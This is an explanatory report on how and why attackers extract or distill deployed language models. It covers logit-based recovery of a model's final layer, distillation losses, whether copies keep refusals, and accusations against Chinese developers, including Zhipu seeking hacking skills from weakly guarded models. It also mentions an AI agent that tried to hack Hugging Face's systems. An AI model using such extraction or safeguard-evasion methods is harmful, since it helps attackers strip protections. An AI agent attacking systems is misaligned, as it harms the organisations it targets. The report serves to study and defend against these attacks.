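# Why attackers extract deployed language models, and what follows

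## What model extraction is and what a copy can contain

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model, or recovering part of it, using only its answers to queries. The extraction of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, has become a commercial and political dispute. A developer who has spent heavily on training a model has to let strangers query it to earn money from it, and every answer contains some information about how the model behaves.

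There are two main explanations for why people extract models. One is that they want a model that reasons or writes code about as well as a leading one, for much less money. The other is that they want a version without the safeguards, which will help with a cyberattack or a weapon when the original would refuse. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what passes from a model into its copy, and that depends first on what an outsider can see.

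### What an outsider can see

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT stay on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner. People can use the model through a chat website or app. Customers' software can use it through an API (application programming interface), which accepts prompts and returns answers, thousands at a time, for a fee per token. Cloud companies resell access to the same models. Others sell access on a grey market. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that use networks of fraudulent accounts to resell Claude where the company does not offer it.

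Whatever the route, an attacker mainly gets text back. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show the probability of the token the model chose, but no information about the alternatives. Many recent models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies usually obscure the full trace from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

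### Recovering the parameters

*JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides extraction from language models into component extraction, which targets the weights or the design, and functionality extraction, which targets the behaviour. Component extraction is closer to what most people would call "stealing a model", but it has turned out to be much less useful.

Its best-known success is the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The attack exploits the model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while *h*, the model's width, is typically a few thousand. Every list of scores therefore lies in the same *h*-dimensional space, however many prompts the attacker sends. An attacker can find *h* by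 collecting the scores for more than *h* random prompts and counting the independent directions among them. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped growing at 2,048, which is the model's published width. The same calculation also yields the final matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

No commercial API returned full lists of scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and then subtracted the bias from the results. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars, and learned that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, they recovered only the width, for about 200 dollars, and estimated that recovering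 the matrix would cost 2,000 dollars.

That was one layer of a deep network. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering more, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Under today's restrictions, Ellis and colleagues can still roughly estimate a model's dimensions. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average across 32 open models, and their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% for models above three billion parameters. The attack recovers no weights and typically needed some 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost 400,000 dollars at an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters,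 so anyone who wants a working model has to copy behaviour instead.

Carlini and colleagues also repeat an older distinction between attacks that aim for fidelity and attacks that aim for accuracy. A copy has fidelity if it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, and accuracy if it performs as well as the original in some domain. Attacks that copy behaviour nearly always aim for accuracy, so a copy that matches the original at mathematics may differ from it on any other subject, including which requests it refuses.

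### Distillation, step by step

The method for copying a model's behaviour is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Papers call the queried model the "teacher" or "victim" and the new one the "student" or "surrogate". This report uses "original model" and "copy".

The copier begins by choosing prompts. Zhao and colleagues distinguish broad, varied sets meant to transfer general ability from narrow sets aimed at a particular skill. Anthropic gives an example of a narrow prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks like ordinary work, but sending tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts looks like an attempt to assemble a training set.

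Next the copier sends the prompts and stores the answers. Developers count extraction in exchanges, each made up of one prompt and its answer. Some answers will be wrong, cut short or useless, so the copier filters them. This is easy when a machine can check the answers, for example when the answer is a sum with a known result or a program that must pass tests. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier attack to extract coding ability that ran such checks and discarded poor answers before training.

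Training seldom starts from nothing. The copier takes a base model, often an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter), and adjusts its weights until the stored answers become more probable. For a single exchange the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer that the original wrote, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the copy, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the next one. *SODA* (2026), a paper on copying closed models, calls this the dominant approach. Suppose the original's answer has three tokens, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9,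 the product is about 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43.

A lower loss under the formula means that the copy is more likely to write what the original wrote, including its mannerisms, whether or not the answer is true or safe. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that, for models that operate websites, the text contains both the original's decisions and its phrasing, and a small copy has to learn the two together. The formula covers only prompts that were sent to the original. How the copy responds to other prompts depends on the base model and on how far the training generalises.

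More information from the original allows a richer loss. If the copier can see the probability $q$ that the original gave to every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the usual choice is to minimise the divergence between the two distributions at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the original model, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns 0.90 to Canberra and 0.08 to Sydney. The text shows only "Canberra", but the distribution also shows that Sydney was the most likely mistake and how likely it was, so the copy learns more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when only the text is visible, $q$ becomes 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for every other token, which reduces the second formula to the first. Matching distributions also requires both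 models to split text into the same tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* notes that the strongest models usually offer neither the distribution nor the shared vocabulary, so copiers usually have only the text.

Copiers who can see only the original model's text can do more than train a copy to imitate it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), the copy writes its own answers, another model learns to distinguish them from the original's, and training rewards the copy for answers that are hard to distinguish from the original's. The Frontier Model Forum describes copiers who ask the original to grade answers and explain its grading, then train the copy on the explanations.

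When a model shows its reasoning trace, the copier uses the same training formula, but the target text includes every intermediate step before the answer. *TraceForge* (2026) cites several earlier systems that gained from this, including the smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on curated reasoning data from its R1 model. If the trace is hidden, a copier can make up some of the loss by inventing the working. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment on copying GPT-5.6-Luna, which shows its answers but no trace. A separate model wrote plausible working for each answer. Training on the invented working plus the answer beat training on the answer alone by 8.93 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 6.40 points on MATH-500, a harder set. The questions, answers and base model were the same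 in both conditions, so the difference comes from the working. It is unknown how much more the genuine traces would have added, because the experimenters could not see them.

To say how well a copy turned out, one needs three scores on the same test: the copy's, the original's and the base model's. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{copy} - \text{base}}{\text{original} - \text{base}}$$

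If the base model scores 40, the original 80 and the copy 70, the copy has recovered 30 of the 40 points between the base model and the original, or 75% of the gap. Saying that the copy reaches 88% of the original's score would be true but misleading, because the base model reached 50% before any copying. If the base model had scored 60, the same copy would have recovered only half the gap. The measure becomes unstable when the base model's score is already close to the original's, because it then divides by a very small number. It also applies to only one test at a time, since a copy can recover most of the gap in coding and almost none in general knowledge.

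### Which safeguards are in the answers

Developers keep a model from helping with harmful requests in two quite different ways, and discussions of extraction often run them together.

Trained refusals are a model's learned tendency, stored in its weights, to decline harmful requests. For example, if somebody asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, the model writes that it can't help. External safeguards include classifiers that scan prompts and answers, monitoring of accounts over time, and bans. The company that serves the model carries these out with separate software or human staff.

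A copy cannot acquire external safeguards, such as account monitoring or filters that block requests, because they are not part of the text the model writes. The copy is a file on the copier's own computers, where the original provider does not monitor its use. At most, the copy might learn to imitate the notices shown when a request is blocked, if the copier carelessly left them in the training data.

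A copy might learn the original's trained refusals, since a refusal is an answer like any other. If the prompts include harmful requests and the copier keeps the original's replies, the copy will learn to refuse from the loss above. If the prompts are all about programming, the data will contain few or no refusals, and the copy will keep only those of its base model's refusals that survive the new training. Even then the outcome is hard to predict without an experiment, because a copy sometimes picks up traits from answers that have no obvious connection with them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traces two odd behaviours of a Gemini model largely to the model that wrote its training answers, and finds that filtering the answers often failed to remove such behaviours. By contrast, in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna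 and Gorlla, 2026), copies trained on a heavily censored Chinese model got better at financial reasoning and picked up none of the censorship.

Developers' statements differ on this. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, which is a prediction about what a copy inherits. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, refers instead to developers who copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". This criticism concerns what the copier fails to build afterwards, and it could be fair even if the copy kept every trained refusal.

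### Extraction, theft and permission

Model extraction differs from stealing the weights. A burglar or disloyal employee who takes the weight file has the original model with its full capabilities. Its trained refusals remain until someone removes them, but its external safeguards stay behind on the company's servers. Unlike the thief, an extractor has to supply prompts and a base model, and the resulting copy is rarely exact.

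Authorised distillation uses the same procedure as extraction. Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the Frontier Model Forum also counts distillation as authorised when an open model's licence allows it. Developers use "illicit distillation" to mean covert, large-scale distillation without their permission. They have a commercial interest in the term, and its fairness is disputed. The Forum concedes that every method on its list has benign uses.

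### Motive, effect and later use

A hypothetical firm wants a cheaper coding assistant, so it sends a leading model a million programming questions and trains an open-weight base model on the answers. The copy programs well but refuses less often than the original, because its training data contained no examples of refusal. The firm publishes the weights, and a year later a criminal unknown to the firm downloads them and uses the model to write malware.

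The firm wanted a capable model. Its copy was capable but had weaker safeguards, and the harm came from someone who had extracted nothing. An observer could not have inferred the firm's intentions from the malware or foreseen the danger from its ordinary commercial motive. Attackers may also have motives other than gaining capability or avoiding safeguards. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that a successful extraction can also help an attacker recover training data or construct inputs that fool a model.

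Motive, the effect of copying, and later use each require different evidence. Evidence of motive, if there is any, is in what the extractor asked the original model and what they did with the copy. Testing the copy alongside its base model and the original shows the effect of copying. Evidence of later use comes only from the conduct of people who misuse AI, most of whom have never trained a model.

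## What theory says attackers should want

Researchers began listing reasons to extract a model in 2016, when commercial models were small classifiers that did not refuse requests. Most of those reasons also apply to language models. Researchers later added the desire for a copy without safeguards, which is the reason with the least evidence behind it.

### The motives in the literature

Amazon and BigML ran services on which customers could upload data and train a small predictive model, and BigML let them charge other people for each query. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how cheaply an outsider could copy such a model. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and turns the total into a confidence $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. Reversing the last step gives

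$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

This is a linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model. Decision trees needed a different method, but extracting a tree trained on German credit records still took only 1,150 queries. At BigML's prices, those queries would have cost a customer between 12 cents and 6 dollars.

Tramèr and colleagues suggested three "possible motivations" for extracting a model. A user might want to avoid query fees, learn something about the private data it was trained on, or study a spam or malware filter to evade it. The researchers had trained every target themselves, in their own accounts, and had no attackers to observe, so the list describes what an attacker could gain.

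*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts the motives for extraction into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that was expensive for someone else to train. An attacker doing reconnaissance copies a model to attack the original later, for instance by finding inputs that it misclassifies. Such inputs are easier to find with a copy because the attacker can inspect its weights. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adds that rehearsing on a copy avoids queries that the original model's operator might detect.

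An attacker who wants to steal a model needs a copy with high accuracy, while one who is planning further attacks needs high fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Suppose the original answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A thief can use any copy that also gets 80 right, even if its 20 mistakes fall on different questions. The two models would then agree on only 60 questions, and the copy would mislead someone planning an attack about the other 40. Fidelity is also harder to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks give informative answers on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and that finding those inputs can take a number of queries exponential in the network's width.

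Papers on language models mostly assume that the attacker is a thief. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the attackers are competitors who replicate a model's capabilities without paying the development costs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) models a contest between a developer, who must keep answers useful to customers, and a copier, who adapts to the developer's defences. Its experiments measure the copier's success by accuracy on mathematics problems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compare six extraction attacks by the copy's ability, its agreement with the original and the quality of its text, but do not measure refusals separately.

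The idea of extracting a model to escape its safeguards appears mostly in passing. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes an adversary who wants much of a model's usefulness "under lower cost or weaker governance". The Frontier Model Forum warns of malicious actors who distil coding ability for cyberattacks, but it treats the missing safeguards as a result of copying, not the reason for it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, go further and write that cheap extraction fostered WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots for criminals, but the passage doesn't describe anyone extracting a model to build either one.

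The wish for cheap capability is the only motive based on what real extractors have done, and even this motive is inferred. In their survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues cite "ongoing allegations" that AI developers copy commercial models to match them at much lower cost, and acknowledge that some of the claims are contested. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, infers the motive from the scale and persistence of the campaigns that American companies have reported. Its report, also titled *Adversarial Distillation*, argues that Chinese firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in extraction if it did not help them. The Center also admits that outsiders cannot measure the benefit, because they would have to train the same model twice, with and without the extracted answers.

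Laboratory research supports the idea that attackers could use a copy of a model as a private stand-in for the original. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers trained a model to mimic a closed one and then developed their attack on the imitation. That shows the method can work, but not that criminals use it. Wang and Luan rely on papers from 2016 and 2017 for their list of attacks that extraction makes possible.

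### When extraction pays

Anyone thinking of extracting a model has alternatives. They could download an open-weight model or pay to use the original. Extraction pays, for a given aim, if

$$V(\text{copy}) - V(\text{best model already available}) > C$$

where $V$ is what a model is worth to this person for this aim, and $C$ is the cost of the queries, the training, the effort of avoiding detection and the risk of getting caught.

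Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some test and the original scores 80. The copier starts from the open-weight model and recovers half the gap, so the copy scores 70. Suppose also that this takes a million exchanges with answers of 4,000 tokens each. At $25 per million tokens, those four billion tokens cost $100,000. If the copier has no other costs, extraction is profitable when the ten extra points are worth more than $100,000, or $10,000 a point.

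Claude Opus 5 cost 25 dollars per million output tokens. Anthropic charges 20 dollars for its successor, Opus 5.5, which lowers the bill to 80,000 dollars. Stronger models cost more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of 40 dollars and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a starting price of 50, so the same number of tokens would cost 160,000 or 200,000 dollars. Prompts add little to the bill, since a million prompts of 500 tokens cost 2,000 dollars at Opus 5.5's price of 4 dollars per million input tokens.

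Four billion tokens is plausible. The Center for a New American Security cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training where R1 learned to imitate good answers. But real exchanges may well be longer than 4,000 tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has estimated the volume of the campaigns that Anthropic reported, and his figures imply roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, the bill could be two to six times as large.

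The value of the ten points depends on who gets them. A company that wants to sell its own model can't pass off the original as its product, so its best alternative to a copy is an open-weight model that every rival can also download. A ten-point lead over that model might be worth millions to the company. If it already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, the fees hardly matter compared with the risk of a ban or a lawsuit. But the lead lasts only until somebody releases an open-weight model that scores 70, so the company has to earn its whole return before then.

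A customer who wants to avoid fees instead compares the copy with the original, which is the best model already available to them. The copy scores ten points lower, so it has to save them enough money to compensate. If the copy costs 5 dollars per million tokens to run and the original costs 25, the customer saves 20 dollars per million and recovers the 100,000 dollars after five billion tokens, which is more than they bought for the training. Only a heavy user would gain, and a heavy user who would accept a weaker model could run the open-weight one without extracting anything.

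### What extraction adds for someone who wants no refusals

An attacker who wants help with forbidden requests needs a model that is both capable and likely to comply. A crude measure of a model's value to this attacker is its test score multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers. The numbers below are again illustrative, and the 50% for an unaltered copy is only a placeholder.

| Model | Score | Harmful requests answered | Score × share |
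|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Open-weight model as released | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Open-weight model with refusals removed | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Copy, otherwise unaltered | 70 | 50% | 35 |
| Copy with refusals removed | 70 | 95% | 66.5 |

Removing the refusals from the open-weight model adds 27 points and costs almost nothing, because other people have already published versions without them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 study from West Point, reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on these "abliterated" models. Also extracting the original adds another 9.5 points for 100,000 dollars. An attacker who extracts the original but leaves the copy's refusals in place gets 35 points, well below the 57 for the downloadable abliterated model.

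An attacker who only wants a model that doesn't refuse requests has no good reason to extract one. They can start from an open-weight model altered to stop refusing, and extraction adds only capability.

The same comparison weakens the case for building a private copy to rehearse attacks on, since an attacker may be able to rehearse on a downloaded model instead. Kaunismaa and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, were developed on a weaker model and then also worked on a stronger one.

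### Where the motives merge

All of this assumes that an attacker's wish for capability is separable from their wish for no safeguards, which is sometimes false. The crude measure also treats each point as equally useful, but a dangerous task may require a minimum score. If the task requires 65, the altered open-weight model at 60 is useless for it, while the copy at 70 is very useful. An attacker with that task in mind would be extracting capability in order to do what the safeguards exist to prevent.

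Extraction can transfer dangerous capabilities even if the original model never answers a harmful question. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on a guarded model's harmless answers, which closed about 40% of the gap between those models and an unrestricted leading model on dangerous tasks. The models they downloaded had already been abliterated, so they didn't need extraction to remove refusals.

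Developers can reduce what such an attacker gains by exposing a model with a lower score. Anthropic reroutes many biology and cybersecurity requests from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models. If the attacker sees a model that scores 70 instead of 80, a copier who recovers half the gap gets to 65. But rerouting depends on recognising a request as risky, and harmless questions from a neighbouring field may not look risky.

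A government may want a strong model that no foreign company can withdraw and that doesn't refuse requests from its security services. The Center for a New American Security points out that China's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. This later use does not show that anybody extracted a model to escape its refusals, and a capable open-weight model would have served the same agencies.

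Dollar costs also don't fully reflect the constraints on Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their supply of chips. Extraction produces training data on American computers, which leaves the developers' own free for other work. This makes extraction more attractive than the model above implies, because it lets developers do more with the chips they have, apart from any money it saves.

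### What each motive predicts

Attackers with different motives should leave different traces, but the topics of their queries are weaker evidence of motive than they seem. The Frontier Model Forum expects someone who wants technical reasoning to send hard science questions, and someone planning cyberattacks to concentrate on advanced coding. But a company building a coding assistant would also concentrate on advanced coding.

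How a copier handles refusals should reveal more. A commercial copier collects few refusals and probably discards them as useless. Someone building a stand-in to search for jailbreaks has to collect and keep refusals, because a stand-in that answers everything can't show which prompts would get past the original. Someone who wants a model without safeguards has to delete the refusals. That person and the commercial copier may end up with the same training data, so they have to be distinguished by whether they sought out refusals in order to remove them.

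A developer who does the extra work of training a copy to refuse before release probably did not extract the original to escape refusals. Missing safeguards are weaker evidence of motive, because the developer may have left them out deliberately or neglected to add them. The table shows what the reasoning above predicts for each motive. Dangerous capability has its own row because it combines two motives.

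| Motive | Topics queried | Choice of target | Refusals in the harvested data | Safeguards added before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at lower cost | Coding, mathematics, science, use of tools | The most capable model, with a quick switch when a better one appears | Few; discarded as useless or left in by accident | As many as customers and regulators demand |
| Avoiding fees | The copier's own routine work | The model the copier already pays for | Few; discarded if they get in the way | None, since the copy stays in-house |
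| No safeguards, and nothing else | No extraction expected; otherwise a broad mix that includes forbidden requests | A permissive model, even if it is weaker | Deliberately deleted or replaced with compliant answers | None; the copier removes any that remain |
| A dangerous capability | Harmless questions close to the dangerous field | The strongest model in that field | Deleted, or avoided by asking only harmless questions | None |
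| A private stand-in for attacks | Borderline and forbidden requests | The particular model the attacker plans to attack | Collected and kept, because the copy has to refuse as the original does | None, since the attacker keeps the copy secret |

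## What companies and agencies report about extraction campaigns

Almost everything the public knows about real extraction campaigns comes from the companies whose models were copied and from the American government. Between February and September 2026, they published a series of accusations, nearly all against Chinese AI developers. The accusers say a lot about what the copiers asked for, less about what they did with the answers, and almost nothing about how they handled refusals, which would be the best evidence of motive.

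### The accusations, from February to September

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to extract Gemini, Google's main model. In the one case it covers in detail, somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google inferred that the sender wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

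Google also tracks government-backed hackers, and during 2025 it saw none of them attack its models directly. They used Gemini to research their targets, write phishing messages and debug code. As far as Google could tell, the people copying Gemini were not the ones hacking with it. Google mentions as a possibility that an adversary could copy a coding model to use it "in an environment without guardrails".

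Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February that they were victims of distillation attacks. OpenAI raised the problem in a memo to Congress that month.

In a post on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training the model that the exchanges were meant for. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

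On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo named no company. According to a summary by Even Keel News (2026), Kratsios also wrote that these actors deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models. No other official statement comes as close to alleging that copiers want a model without safeguards, but the summary gives no example. Even if the allegation is true, a company that strips the safeguards from a copy may have made the copy for other reasons.

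In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group that makes the Qwen models, of the largest known extraction attack against Anthropic. AsiaOne carried the story as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's much longer September account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese developers and gives a far higher figure for Alibaba than the June accusation did.

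On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory about Chinese developers copying American models. The agencies named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They listed which American models each company had queried and for what purpose, but did not give the number of exchanges.

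### The campaigns side by side

The table lists the campaigns for which the accusers gave some detail. "Agentic" work means multi-step tasks that a model carries out using tools, with little supervision.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | What the copier sought | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts to Gemini | Reasoning in languages other than English | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
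| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe answers | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools | Anthropic, February |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Not given | Coding and agentic functions | NSA, CISA and FBI |
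| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces for software engineering and long agentic tasks | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, partly from customers' requests | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, partly from customers' coding requests | Anthropic, September |
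| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces; in a further campaign, cyber capabilities | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Better answers to its own users' conversations and coding sessions | Anthropic, September |

The five counts from September add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. The counts cover such different lengths of time that the totals are a poor guide to how intensively each company was copying. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent roughly 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, while Moonshot sent roughly 250,000 a day over three months. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million a day. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or some 850 per account.

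*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives a headline figure of 44.8 million exchanges for four companies. That figure combines Anthropic's February counts with its June count for Alibaba, which was 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. The June count overlaps with the 151 million for May to July, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. SCSP warns that all these numbers are allegations by the provider, are lower bounds, and cover different periods. The amount of work per exchange also varies, because a model may need hundreds of exchanges to finish one long coding task.

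Even so, the scale suggests that Alibaba wanted more than a model without refusals. At 4,000 tokens per exchange and 25 dollars per million tokens, the figures used earlier for a hypothetical copier, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about 15 million dollars at list price. Alibaba probably paid much less. The resellers that Chinese companies use charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and some run on stolen credentials. But even at a discount, the campaign took far more effort than downloading a model without refusals, which anyone can do for free.

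The accused companies have even less reason than most to extract a model just to get one without refusals. They all build their own models, so they already decide what those models refuse. If Alibaba wanted a Qwen model without refusals, it could train one without prompting Claude.

The companies' requests also fit the commercial explanation. Customers pay for reasoning, coding and agentic work, and MiniMax switched to the newest Claude within a day, as one would expect of a company that wants the best answers available. The previous section predicted that a commercial copier would add as many safeguards as its customers and regulators demand. DeepSeek apparently used Claude to add a restriction of this kind during the extraction itself. Anthropic saw it ask Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, and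 inferred that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer away from these topics.

These disclosures are good evidence about what large developers want but poor evidence about everyone else. Anthropic describes the hallmarks of an attack as massive volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus, and detectors built around those features will find large companies. A small group that collected a few thousand answers for a private model might go undetected or be mistaken for ordinary misuse.

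### Zhipu's pursuit of cyber capabilities

The commercial explanation fits the campaign by Zhipu less well. Zhipu makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai outside China. Most of what Anthropic reports about the campaign resembles the other cases. According to Anthropic, over ten days in June, Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and used Claude to clean up the traces for training.

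Before the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from a leading American model. Its researchers turned public datasets of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They wanted the American model to solve the challenges so that they could train on its solutions.

Zhipu's researchers first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable has stronger safeguards against cyber misuse than other Claude models, and these degraded the results until the researchers gave up. They then switched to the top model of another American developer, which Anthropic does not name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

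This is the only case in the disclosures where a copier chose a model for its weak safeguards, but anyone who collects answers about hacking needs a model that will provide them. Zhipu started with the best-guarded model and settled for others when that failed, which suggests that it wanted the hacking skill and saw the safeguards as an obstacle. It did not need another model's weak safeguards to make GLM more compliant, because it could do that in its own training.

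Zhipu may have wanted the skill to raise its benchmark scores and win customers in the security business, who have their own complaints about safeguards. Lambert and Brand, who discuss open models on the Interconnects podcast, describe one such case at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an AI agent tried to hack the company's systems, its staff wanted to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but the guardrails blocked them, so they used a GLM model instead. Zhipu may also have wanted an offensive tool, for itself or for the Chinese state. Anthropic's account doesn't settle which reason is right. Whatever the reason, the safeguards exist to restrict this skill, so the two motives merge here.

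Anthropic's totals don't show whether the cyber campaign was large or small. Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges are under 2% of the September total, and most of them had nothing to do with hacking, but they cover only 17 days in June and July. Anthropic dates the cyber campaign only as "more recently", so some or all of it may fall outside the count. More importantly, the solutions came mainly from the other developer's model, and Anthropic could count only what passed through Claude, which was mostly grading.

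### Grading, cleaning and serving customers

The accused companies used Claude for several jobs besides producing text to train on directly, and the exchange counts include some of these jobs.

Extraction campaigns used Claude heavily to grade answers and clean data. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's better attempts at a task, so something has to judge which attempts are better. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek was using Claude for this, and in September that Zhipu and Xiaomi were also using it to judge answers. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu. Most were used to clean up material that Zhipu had already extracted, so a count of only the answers used for training would be much lower.

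Some of the work was ordinary engineering, and using Claude to write software is not copying it. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and research model design. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used Claude to write the software that turned them into training data. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for internal software development, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product. Anthropic objects to all these uses because it does not offer Claude in China.

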